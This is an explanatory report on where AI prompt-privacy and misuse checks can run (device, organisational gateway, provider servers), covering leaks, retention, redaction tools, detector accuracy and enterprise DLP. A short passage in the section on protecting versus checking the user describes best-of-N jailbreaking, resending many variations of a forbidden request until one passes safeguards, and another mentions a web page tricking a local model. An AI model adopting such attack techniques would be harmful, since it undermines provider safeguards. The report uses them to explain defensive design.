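# Where an AI safety check should sit: on the device, at a gateway or on the provider's servers

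## The path of a prompt and the places a check can sit

People send an AI chatbot prompts made of text, and often files, images or speech. A large language model on the provider's servers produces the reply. A prompt is often private and may contain a list of symptoms, a draft contract or an account of a quarrel at work. Users and employers want software to remove names and trade secrets before an outside company gets them. Providers want to catch people who are trying to write malware or plan an attack, and some governments want services to look for illegal material. These checks can run on the user's device, at a point on an employer's network, or on the provider's servers, and their location determines who has already read the prompt by the time they run.

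Much of the dispute is about when a check should run. Some argue that a filter protects privacy only if it runs before anyone else has a copy of the prompt. Others reply that a check on the provider's servers can protect people well enough if strict rules govern storage and access, and that some harms are visible only from there. Judging these claims requires knowing where copies of the prompt are made.

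### From the keyboard to the training data

For example, a hospital clerk might paste a patient's discharge letter into a chatbot in her browser and ask for a summary. The table shows the path the letter takes.

| Where the letter is | Who can read it there |
|---|---|
| Her device | The clerk, and any software that has permission to read her browser |
| The chatbot's web page | Also outside companies whose scripts the provider has put on the page |
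| The hospital's network | Nobody, if the traffic stays encrypted; the hospital, if it decrypts the traffic |
| The provider's front end | The provider, and contractors that host its systems |
| The model | The provider's software, including any safety classifier (a model, usually smaller than the assistant, that labels text as allowed or not) |
| The provider's logs | Staff with access, administrators of a business account, and authorities with a legal claim |
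| Human review | Reviewers at the provider or its contractors |
| Later uses | Engineers who train new models, and possibly users of those models, if one reproduces the text |

Other software on the clerk's own device may also read the letter. The security firm Koi Security found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with over 6 million users, was collecting conversations from ten AI platforms. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge after a manual review. Collection was on by default, and users couldn't turn it off. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the extension copied prompts, replies, timestamps and the name of the model to two remote servers, and people who had installed it for another purpose got the new code through an automatic update.

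The web page leaks more routinely. Like most commercial sites, chatbots load scripts from analytics and advertising firms, and a script can read whatever the page displays. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and recorded the outgoing traffic. Trackers received the conversation's title from 21 sites and the full prompt from nine. A chatbot composes a title for each conversation from the user's prompt and puts it in the page's title field, which tracking scripts have always collected. On some health chatbots, trackers received the whole of a test prompt about anxiety and sleeplessness. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker.

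In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party. Most shared the web address or identifier of a conversation, not its words. Three, however, sent readable pieces of both prompt and reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets a site's owner replay a visitor's session. No filter on the provider's servers can stop these leaks, because the browser sends the data directly to the third party.

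The browser sends the letter over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The hospital can see which site the clerk is visiting, but it can't read what she writes there unless it decrypts the traffic. To do that, it installs its own certificate on staff computers, which lets a gateway (a server all traffic must pass through) stand in for the chatbot's site. The gateway decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA explains in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019). Cloudflare, a network company that sells such gateways, says in *Monitor prompts and responses* that customers who turn on decryption can review what their users ask supported AI applications and the answers they receive.

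The letter then reaches the provider and its contractors. In its *Sub-processor List* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named Cloudflare as the content delivery network for its business products, so the same firm may serve the hospital at one step and the provider at the next. Jazlan and colleagues describe how the provider's software combines the prompt with the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far and "memories" from past chats, then sends it all to the model. A check at this point can therefore judge a request in a context that a filter on a single outgoing message lacks.

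After the reply, the copies remain for periods that depend on the provider and on what happened in the chat. For consumer accounts, OpenAI commits in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) to deleting chats within 30 days of the user deleting them, with exceptions for legal duties, security and abuse. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets a default of 18 months, and Google keeps chats for 72 hours even when a user has turned activity saving off. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company deletes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, however, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain after the text is gone.

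People read some of the copies. Google has reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of chats, and it keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It detaches a chat from the user's account before passing it to a contractor, which helps protect the clerk but does little for a patient named in the letter. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which leaves them to redact it by hand.

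The later uses are the hardest to undo. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Policies are indirect evidence of practice, and companies change them, but they show what a company has reserved the right to do. Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not change models already trained on it. OpenAI also uses past chats to personalise advertisements on its cheaper European plans if the user consents.

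### Capture, ingestion and retention

*Capture* is the moment a copy of a user's input first exists where another party can read it. *Ingestion* happens when the AI provider receives the input on its own servers, whether or not it then stores it. *Retention* means keeping the input or output after the provider has answered the request.

Different parties capture the letter at different points. The operator of a rogue extension captures it on the clerk's laptop, an advertising firm captures it in the browser, and the hospital captures it at the gateway, all before it reaches the provider, which captures it at ingestion. A filter at the hospital's gateway therefore acts before the provider captures the letter but after the hospital has. Advice to filter "before capture" is incomplete unless it specifies which party's capture is meant.

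The employer can capture a prompt even if it never reaches the provider. According to Cloudflare's *Logging options*, a customer can have the gateway store prompts whether a rule allows or blocks the request. When a request is blocked, the hospital holds a copy of a letter that the AI company never saw. The gateway encrypts the stored copy with a key that the hospital supplies, and Cloudflare cannot decrypt it. But Cloudflare's software must handle the unencrypted text to test it against the rules, so the encryption protects only the stored copy.

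A provider can also process a prompt without retaining it. Some business customers have *zero data retention* (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to keep their inputs and outputs after answering, usually with exceptions. This mattered when The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, obtained a court order that made the company preserve even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told its customers that the order did not cover ZDR traffic because there was nothing in storage to preserve. OpenAI's servers had still received those prompts, and its models had processed them. ZDR removes the risk of a later demand for stored data, but the customer still relies on the provider's word about what happens during processing.

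### Protecting the user and checking the user

"Filtering" covers two different jobs. *Redaction* means finding sensitive items in a text and removing or replacing them before the text goes further, for example by changing a patient's name to "Patient A" and deleting the date of birth. It protects the user, or the people the user writes about, from everyone further along the path. *Misuse detection* means examining inputs or outputs for signs that a user is trying to do harm or break the rules. It serves the provider, the employer or the public.

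The two checks need to sit in nearly opposite places. Redaction works best at the start of the path, because each later step adds readers, and the clerk has little reason to sabotage a tool that helps her. A filter on the provider's servers can still keep the patient's name out of the logs and the training data, but only after the provider has received it.

Someone who wants help with an attack, on the other hand, controls the laptop and can remove any check that runs on it. They can also spread the attempt over many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them may look insignificant. For this reason, Anthropic has since June 2026 required 30 days' retention for its most capable class of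 models, even from most customers that had ZDR. The best place to detect misuse is where the user cannot interfere and many requests can be compared, but that is also where the user has the least privacy.

Workplace software complicates this division. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which stops sensitive data from leaving an organisation, redacts or blocks the letter to protect the hospital and its patients from the AI company. The same rule on the same gateway also watches the clerk on the hospital's behalf. Whether it counts as protection or monitoring depends on whose text one is worried about.

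In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a post on his blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks whom AI assistants work for. He argues that once a capable model can read everything on a phone, the important question is who may query it. Running the model locally does not determine who that is.

### Warning, blocking and reporting

What a check does with its result therefore matters as much as where it runs. It may warn the user and let her decide, block the message, or report to someone else. A local warning or block adds no reader to the path, but a report does, because its recipient learns something about the text and also captures any excerpt the report includes.

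*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool of the warning kind, a browser extension that reviews ChatGPT and Claude conversations for risks and alerts the user, without cooperation from the providers. It waits until the chatbot has finished replying and the page has been still for 1.5 seconds, then passes up to 12 recent messages to an auditing model. Although the extension runs in the browser, it acts only after the provider has received the messages, so it cannot withhold them. If the auditing model runs on someone else's server, the review also captures those messages a second time.

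Reports can go to different recipients. OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects a serious safety concern, and it reserves the right to share data with government authorities to prevent illegal activity. A reader may welcome alerts to parents but object to reports to the authorities, even though the same classifier could trigger either from the same place on the path.

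### Why a chatbot is not end-to-end encrypted

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use *end-to-end encryption*, under which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sender's device scrambles the message so that only a secret key on the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company passes the scrambled message along without having the key, and it must not be able to learn anything about the content, not even whether it contains a particular word. By that standard, even a "match found" report sent from a phone to an authority discloses something about the message. The dispute over client-side scanning (checking content on a user's device for prohibited material and reporting matches to someone else) stems from this disclosure.

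A cloud chatbot encrypts its traffic too, but the provider is the recipient of the messages. Its model needs the readable text because, as Knodel and colleagues point out, it could not give a useful answer from the encrypted version alone. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) adds that someone who copies a friend's message into a chatbot does not strictly break the messaging app's encryption, because the message had already arrived safely when one of its rightful readers passed it to a company.

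There are ways around this, each with a drawback. A model that runs on the user's device keeps the text there, but phones and laptops can hold only smaller models. Mathematical methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but in *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues judge them far from practical at the scale of current models. Large models can already run inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a server designed so that its operator cannot read what it processes, but the user must then trust a chip rather than the mathematics that protects messages in a messaging app.

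### Four positions and four questions

Supporters of on-device checks argue that text that never leaves the device cannot leak from anyone else's servers. Supporters of a gateway check want an organisation to apply one rule to all its members before the AI company receives anything, and they accept that the organisation will be able to read the traffic. Those who want the provider to check on its servers and keep records point to attacks that show up only across many requests. A fourth group would also check on servers, but inside secure enclaves, so that the operator never sees the content.

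These camps disagree about how much privacy a user still has once the provider has received a prompt, and about whether data minimisation law, which limits personal data to what the purpose needs, allows a company to collect first and filter later. They also disagree about how reliably a check works in each place and whether a check introduced for one narrow purpose will grow into wider surveillance.

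## The case for checking on the user's device

People who want checks on the device start from the fact that a company can't leak, hand over or reuse text it never received. This protection doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) argues that the provider's privacy policy decides what happens to a prompt, and that users have no technical way to verify that the provider follows it. A prompt on a provider's servers can be exposed by a hacker, a subpoena, a prying employee or a change in the company's policy. A contract makes some of these less likely. But if software on a hospital clerk's laptop removes the patient's name from a discharge letter before sending it, none of them can expose the name from the provider's servers.

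Jathanna makes the same argument against redaction in the cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services that find personal data in text, but the services run on those companies' servers, so a customer has to send out the raw text, including any personal data, to find out what to redact.

In the strictest version of this approach, a model on the device also writes the answer. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 real chatbot queries that contained personal details, from users who had agreed to share their conversations. A small local model answered each query, and a language model acting as judge compared its answer with one from GPT-4o, a cloud model. The local answer was competitive on 88% of the queries, and nothing left the device. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's cloud models are far stronger. The study also didn't select queries that would be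 hard for a small model. People with hard problems will still want a cloud model, so most work in this area tries to send it the question without the private details.

### Redaction, step by step

The clerk's laptop needs a program that sits between her and the chatbot. SurrogateShield, Jathanna's prototype, goes through five steps.

It first detects the sensitive items. Fixed rules find items with a set format, such as email addresses and card numbers. A number counts as a card number only if its digits pass an arithmetic test that all real ones pass, so a parcel-tracking code isn't usually mistaken for one. A name recogniser then looks for people, places and organisations, and a small language model checks the doubtful cases. Together they cover 22 types of item.

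The program then replaces each item. The simple way is to use a placeholder, so that "Maria Keller" becomes PERSON. SurrogateShield instead inserts a realistic substitute of the same kind, such as "Joan Price", so the sentence still reads normally. Jathanna scored how closely the altered queries matched the originals in meaning and got 94.85% with substitutes and 81.59% with placeholders. The score compares only the queries, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of the answers. Placeholders also show an attacker where something is missing. When Jathanna had a Claude model try to recover 196 hidden values, it recovered three from the text with placeholders and none from the text with substitutes. That difference is too small to be strong evidence that substitutes hide values better.

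The third step is to store the mapping from false names to real ones in an encrypted file on the laptop. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a similar tool that discards the mapping when the session ends.

Next the program sends the altered text. The whole conversation usually has to be sent to a chatbot's model again with every new message, so a tool that altered only the newest message would send the provider the real name on the second turn. SurrogateShield therefore keeps two versions of the conversation, the real one for the clerk's screen and an altered one for the provider.

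Last, the program restores the originals in the reply. If the model has shortened the false name "Joan Price" to "Joan", the program searches for parts of the name and then for near matches. A freer paraphrase can leave the false name in place, which creates a separate hazard in a discharge summary. The program also needs its own window, because restoring the real names inside the chatbot's page would expose them to the tracking scripts there.

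The five steps add little delay. On an ordinary laptop, SurrogateShield's detection and replacement took about 26 milliseconds per query, while a cloud model takes about a second to reply.

### Calculating with hidden values

Substitutes can make the answer wrong when the model has to calculate. If the clerk asks for the date of a follow-up visit two weeks after discharge and the program has replaced the discharge date with a random one, the answer is useless. The tool in *Veil-Then-Reveal* instead shifts the date by a secret number of days and reverses the shift in the model's answer. With a shift of 40 days, the laptop sends a discharge date of 3 March as 12 April, the model adds two weeks and returns 26 April, and the laptop subtracts 40 days to get the correct date, 17 March.

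Shifting works for dates because it preserves the gaps between them, but it doesn't work for every number. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, give the example of a user with $1,234 in the bank and $1,000 of rent to pay. If a tool changes the figures to $1,500 and $980, the cloud model answers that $520 will be left, and no lookup table can turn that into the correct $234. PAAC therefore goes back to placeholders, but gives each one a type. The cloud model sees only BALANCE and RENT and writes an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE. The device then puts in the real numbers and does the calculation.

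PAAC extends this to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a booking system. The cloud model plans each step using placeholders for private values. The device fills in the real values, runs the tool, summarises the result, hides any new private items in the summary and sends it to the cloud model for the next step. A small model on the device proposes what to hide, following a checklist that the user can edit, but an ordinary program replaces the items using a list that only grows. Items listed in the first turn therefore stay hidden even if a malicious web page later tricks the small model.

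The design assumes an "honest but curious" cloud, which follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the text it receives. The design doesn't hide the types of values, which reveal to the cloud that the user has a balance and pays rent. It also doesn't hide the values from the tools, since an airline can't change a booking without the passenger's name.

In simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, about 6% of the private items still reached the cloud when the policy covered names, email addresses and dates. About 16% did when the policy also covered open-ended categories such as products. Stricter policies also reduced accuracy, from 90% of shop tasks completed correctly with no protection to 59% under the strictest policy. Yuan and colleagues ran the device's four-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre chip more powerful than the hardware in a typical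 user's device.

### How much a detector catches

All of these tools depend on the first step, since a name the detector misses goes out as the clerk typed it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run in a web browser or on a laptop. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 50 million of them for any one piece of text. It labels a whole document in a single pass, looking for eight kinds of item: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also uses the surrounding words, which helps it mask a private person's details and leave public information alone.

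OpenAI measured an F1 score of 96% for the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual set of invented texts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that were sensitive, with recall, the share of sensitive items that the filter caught. Recall, the figure that matters for leaks, was 98%.

Catch rates per item make a filter look more reliable than it is, because most documents contain several items. Suppose a filter catches each item 96% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten items in a document is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so about a third of such documents would leak something. At 98% per item, the chance rises to 82%. Hospital records often contain more than ten items. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard research collection that averages 22 protected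 items per record. At 98% per item, the filter would catch everything in about 64% of records with 22 items.

In practice, a filter's misses are not independent. If it misses an unusual surname once, it will probably miss it on every line. More letters therefore come through clean than if misses were independent, but the failures fall repeatedly on the same patients. In the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues list the people likely to be affected as those with uncommon names, those whose names follow regional conventions, and those whom a text mentions by initials. The filter also has a fixed definition of private information, which an organisation can change only by training the model further. De Bourcy and colleagues recommend human review in medical and legal work, and they don't offer the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

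Independent tests give lower figures than OpenAI's. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter without further training on 32 benchmarks. On texts with labelled personal data, recall ranged from 49% for English financial documents to 85% for the easiest set. It was 82% on invented medical texts, and at that rate the filter would catch every item in only about one in eight letters containing ten items. Uppala counted a catch only when the filter marked exactly the right characters, so some of these misses were partial catches. On the medical texts, two thirds of what the filter flagged was not labelled as personal data, which in a discharge letter could mean losing details that the model needs. F1 scores for names in general text also varied widely by language, from 0.40 in English and 0.27 in Hindi to 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

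OpenAI's own results support this. On one specialised benchmark, the filter's score rose from 54% to 96% after a little extra training. So a hospital that can label some of its own letters may get close to the advertised performance, but a private user who downloads the filter probably won't.

Jathanna reports that SurrogateShield achieved an F1 score of 98.87% on 1,124 queries and that no labelled item reached the provider. These figures should also be read with care because a language model wrote the queries, with invented details, and Jathanna tuned the detector's thresholds on the same set. The detector missed 77 labelled items in the 1,060 queries with detailed records. That is consistent with zero leaks only if replacements made for other items happened to cover the missed ones.

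Ryu and colleagues' test on 600 real queries is a better guide to daily use. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, let 46% of the labelled identifiers through, and adding a stronger name recogniser cut that to 23%. P2Skill uses a local model to split each prompt into parts, answer some of the sensitive parts itself and paraphrase others before sending them. It leaked the least, at 16%, but leaked 27% and 28% with two other local models. Language models are not necessarily better detectors. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), one missed 22% of the personal names in unfamiliar kinds of text.

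### Identity without a name

Even a perfect detector of names would leave some people exposed. Jathanna gives the example of a doctor who writes that she is the only radiologist at a regional hospital and describes a patient in bay 4 with a rare condition. The prompt may contain no personal name or number, yet anyone who knows the hospital can identify the doctor and perhaps the patient. Ordinary facts can also identify someone when combined. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States. SurrogateShield checks for ten such combinations, but no list can cover them all.

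In *PromptGraph*, Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to measure this kind of exposure directly. Their program cuts a prompt into phrases and gives each a privacy score. A phrase scores highly if it matches a known pattern, like an email address, or if hiding it makes a local model much less able to guess something sensitive about the user. By the second test, "after my third round of chemo" would score highly even though it names nobody.

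Hiding every revealing phrase would ruin the question, so the program also estimates how much each phrase helps to make sense of the others. It treats the prompt as a network of phrases, with these dependencies as weighted links. It then looks for the set of phrases to hide that has the highest total privacy score after subtracting a fraction of the weight of every link that hiding them breaks. The fraction sets the balance between privacy and usefulness. The program replaces the chosen phrases with blank placeholders, and the device keeps the key.

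Gu and colleagues tested this against a server that tries to work out the hidden information. The server recovered the exact hidden value about 5% of the time. It inferred the sensitive attribute, such as the user's type of illness, about 35% of the time, compared with 70% when simple pattern rules did the hiding. When the researchers switched off the part that looks for revealing context, exact recovery rose from 5% to 23% in one set of tests, but the answers became clearly more useful on two of the three tasks, because the facts that reveal private information are often the ones the model needs.

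These tests don't include an attacker who has outside records about the user. This is a serious omission, because someone with a staff list can identify the radiologist most easily.

### Scrambling everything

A device can avoid depending on a detector by adding noise to the whole text. Batan Arachchige and colleagues do this to single characters using randomised response, an old survey technique in which people answer a sensitive question partly at random. The device either keeps each character in the prompt or swaps it for one of the other 93 printable characters. The chance of keeping it is e^ε / (e^ε + 93), where a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 5.5, about 72% of characters stay unchanged. The cloud model then receives the altered text with instructions to repair it and do the task.

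The method relies on a language model being able to repair common words easily but not rare ones. "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" is recognisable as "Please call a doctor", but a garbled surname might be any of a dozen names. At ε = 5.5, GPT-4o mini restored 70% of the ordinary words in the medical records and 18% of the sensitive ones. Because the method scrambles all the text, it also scrambles an internal record number in an odd format, which a detector might miss.

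Scrambling makes the prompt worse, and only a narrow range of ε is useful. With ε at 4, almost no sensitive words came back, but only about 5% of ordinary ones did. With ε at 6.5, 64% of the sensitive words came back. At the recommended setting, summaries made from the scrambled records were roughly 80% similar to those made from the originals. Presidio usually preserved more of the meaning because it leaves ordinary text alone. The method also has no step for restoring the right names in the reply.

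The mathematical guarantee of randomised response is weaker than it sounds. The method satisfies *differential privacy*, which limits how much an output can reveal about the input by ensuring that no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another. At ε = 5.5 that factor is about 245 for a single character, and the factors for each character in a word multiply together. In practice the protection rests on the finding that the models tested could not restore the sensitive words. Those models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are weak by current standards, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise setting ε by testing against a strong model. An attacker with a patient list needs only to find the name closest to the altered one. The method also treats common words as safe to restore, and a diagnosis is often a common word.

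*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach in which the device turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, averages them in small groups and adds noise, so the text is never sent. On medical and legal questions, accuracy averaged 73%, against 93% for the same system without noise. The provider has to train its model to accept such input, so a user can't adopt the method alone.

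### Warnings that stay on the device

A device can also check a text without altering it. SurrogateShield warns the user before sending a prompt that combines postcode, birth date and gender. Apple's Communication Safety checks photos on a child's device for nudity, blurs any it detects and offers advice. Unlike the plan Apple announced in 2021 to scan photos bound for its cloud storage, this feature reports to nobody. A false alarm in such a system delays the user by a few seconds and exposes nothing to anyone else.

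The main objection to on-device checks is that users control their devices and can remove the checks. A local check can catch careless mistakes or make someone hesitate, but a provider that used one to detect misuse would be relying on the people it suspects to leave it in place.

Supporters of on-device redaction reply that this hardly matters for their purpose, because the clerk gains nothing by getting a patient's name past her own software. The main threat to on-device redaction is other software on the same device, such as the browser extension that copied people's chats. A program that can read the screen can read the letter before it is redacted, and Gu and colleagues explicitly assume that no such program is present.

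The reply is strongest when the secrets belong to the person typing, but the clerk is protecting a patient's secrets. If the redactor slows her down, or removes a drug name and makes the summary wrong, she has a reason to turn it off, and the patient won't know. A hospital that doesn't want to leave that choice to each employee has to put the check where employees can't turn it off.

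## The case for checking at an organisation's gateway

Banks, hospitals and law firms searched outgoing emails and files for confidential data long before chatbots existed. They now use the same kind of data loss prevention (DLP) software on AI prompts, and they can run it in four places.

An endpoint agent is a program that the IT department installs on each work computer to detect staff uploading files or pasting text. Staff without administrator rights can't remove it. A browser extension can read a chatbot's message box before an employee presses Enter, so it doesn't need to decrypt anything. Both run on the employee's computer, but the employer writes the rules and receives the reports. A network proxy sits between the work computers and the internet and decrypts their traffic using the employer's certificate. An AI gateway handles only requests to AI models, mostly from the organisation's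 own programs, and forwards each one to a provider after applying the organisation's rules.

These tools cover different traffic. If the clerk pastes a discharge letter into a chatbot in her browser, the letter passes through the proxy. If she clicks a "summarise" button in the hospital's own records system, the request goes through the AI gateway.

Supporters of gateway checks argue that one rule covers every employee and every AI company, even if employees have little patience for a slow redaction tool.

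### PayPal's gateway

More than 12,000 developers at the payments company PayPal send their AI requests through a single gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how their team built it. Previously, each application dealt with each AI company directly, using its own keys and its own way of logging and protecting data. Now a developer's program identifies itself with an internal credential, and the gateway checks the request before adding the provider's key. A program that skipped the gateway would have no company key to use.

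For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway also searches the prompt for sensitive items, using fixed patterns and a detection model that PayPal runs on its own machines. Depending on the policy for that use, it blocks the request, masks the items, or swaps them for realistic substitutes and puts the originals back in the reply. Masking is simpler than substitution but can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age rule to a hidden date of birth. If the search can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

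Sasidharan and colleagues don't claim that the gateway catches all sensitive data. The detector's accuracy varies with the type of data. The search runs only where someone has classified a use as needing it, so prompts go unchecked if a use is wrongly left out. Voice calls take a separate path, on which the proxy forwards audio as it arrives. A filter that holds a whole message before releasing it would interrupt the conversation. The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request in a benchmark that covered authentication and routing but not the search for sensitive data.

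### What a redactor costs and what it catches

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, timed that search in *Redacting Personal Data*. Their example is a program that asks a language model to turn a CV into a structured profile. The redactor processes the prompt after the program writes it and before the model receives it, a step that a gateway could also perform.

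The redactor starts with the *known-entity rule*. The program gets the name of the person whose CV it is handling from the company's own records. The redactor then searches the text for "Andre Kowalczyk", "Kowalczyk" and "Andre", and removes every match. A hospital's records system could do the same with the patient's name. This is an advantage over a detector that has to work out from the text alone which words are names, but it disappears when the clerk pastes a letter into a browser, because the proxy has no record of whose letter it is. The rule can also remove ordinary words because it ignores capital letters, so a patient called May Long would lose every "may" and "long" in her letter.

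The next step uses patterns, called regular expressions ("regex" for short), to find items with a set format. Some patterns depend on neighbouring words. The pattern for birth dates removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it does not remove employment dates but would also miss "born on 17 April 1991".

Neither step can find the name of someone the program doesn't know about, such as a referee on a CV or a daughter in a discharge letter. For these the redactor uses a name recogniser, which Yashwant and colleagues took from spaCy, an open-source language toolkit. It sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line, which they had to correct. It also mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, so they added a list of words for it to ignore.

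Finally, the redactor replaces each item with a numbered placeholder, such as PERSON_1, and uses the same placeholder whenever the item recurs. A model can then tell the applicant from the referee, which it couldn't do if both became REDACTED. But the redactor treats "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" as different items, so the applicant becomes PERSON_1 at the top of the CV and PERSON_2 in the summary, and the CV seems to mention three people instead of two. Yashwant and colleagues left the effect of placeholders on the model's answers for later work.

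They compared four designs on 100 invented CVs. The CVs averaged 523 characters and together contained 900 personal items to remove and 600 job-related terms to keep. All four designs used the known-entity rule and the placeholders.

| Design | How it finds unfamiliar names | Median time per CV | Start-up time | Personal items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | It has no way to | 0.2 ms | 0.8 ms | 88.9% |
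| Presidio | spaCy's name recogniser, run through Presidio | 37.6 ms | 5.0 s | 100% |
| Hybrid | Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 30.2 ms | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Fast hybrid | spaCy's name recogniser alone, regex for the rest | 13.5 ms | 1.7 s | 100% |

Every design kept all 600 job terms, though the three with a name recogniser did so only because "jack" was on the list of words to leave alone. The language model took a median of 9.1 seconds to answer, so even Presidio added only 0.41% to the wait. Speed is therefore not a problem, at least for short texts. For a document ten times as long, Yashwant and colleagues expect the fast hybrid to take about 135 milliseconds.

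The perfect scores are weaker evidence. The 100 items that regex missed were the referee's name on each CV, and the program that generated the CVs drew those names from a list of five. The name recogniser's whole lead over regex therefore comes from spotting five names in the same place in a fixed layout. Yashwant and colleagues say that the 100% applies only to these CVs and expect misses on real text. Presidio did far worse on the real chatbot queries that Ryu and colleagues used. *PRvL* (2025) explains that fixed rules are weak because finding personal data requires an understanding of language and context.

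### The order of steps inside the gateway

A redactor protects only copies made after it runs. Many organisations log every prompt and reply so that developers can find faults. If the hospital's gateway logs the letter and then redacts it, the AI company receives a clean version, but the hospital has a second copy of the patient's details in a log that developers can read. If the gateway sends the original letter and redacts only what it logs, the hospital's logs are clean, but the AI company receives the patient's details. Yashwant and colleagues warn against the second arrangement and advise redacting before the call, so that the AI company and the logs receive the same text.

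PayPal's gateway runs its access and data-protection checks first. The service that gathers statistics receives a request only after those checks and doesn't store its contents. The permanent record lists who sent the request, which model answered, how much text the model processed and the cost.

Replies need the opposite order, so a gateway that puts the real names back has to log the reply first, or the names end up in the log. DLP alerts can also undo this protection if they quote the text that triggered them, because the security team's files then gradually fill with some of the most sensitive sentences staff have written.

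Designers also have to decide what happens when the redactor fails. PayPal's gateway refuses the request. Yashwant and colleagues suggest falling back to regex if the name recogniser fails to load, because regex leaks some names, whereas skipping redaction leaks everything. Refusal is safer for patients in theory, but a clerk with forty letters to finish may then use her own phone instead.

Even a well-run gateway concentrates risk, because an attacker who takes it over gets access to the organisation's accounts with all its AI providers. Sasidharan and colleagues call it a high-value target for this reason. Organisations may also come to store more data. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI has been testing a form of safety monitoring that leaves prompts on the customer's own infrastructure.

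### What staff paste, and from which accounts

In March 2023, Samsung Electronics employees pasted semiconductor source code and other company material into ChatGPT, and the company banned generative AI. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes the case and also cites Cyberhaven, a data loss prevention (DLP) vendor, which classed 34.8% of the data workers put into AI tools as sensitive.

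Most figures of this kind come from sellers. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Zscaler, whose proxies inspect companies' traffic, counted over 410 million breaches of DLP rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, 99% more than the year before. A "breach" here is any message that matched a rule, so the total includes false alarms and rises whenever Zscaler's customers write more rules or use ChatGPT more. It also leaves out any messages that bypassed the proxy.

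Verizon's annual report on data breaches draws on a wider range of sources, although Verizon sells security services too. Its announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Verizon also calls the 45% "shadow AI", meaning the use of AI tools the employer hasn't approved. But the report itself, as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), counts regular users whether "authorized or not". More telling, 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-company accounts. Source code was the type of data they submitted most often.

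Personal accounts and devices weaken a gateway to different degrees. If the clerk signs in to her own ChatGPT account on a hospital laptop, the proxy can still read and block the letter, but the AI gateway never receives it. Consumer terms apply to anything that gets past the proxy, without any promises the hospital has negotiated about storage or training. If she photographs the letter with her phone, no hospital system is involved.

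For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed executives and managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Unapproved AI use was common at 26 of them. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public tools, and one operator's data loss prevention software had raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. Staff at another breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. The managers attributed nearly all of this to staff trying to get work done, and none reported a serious incident.

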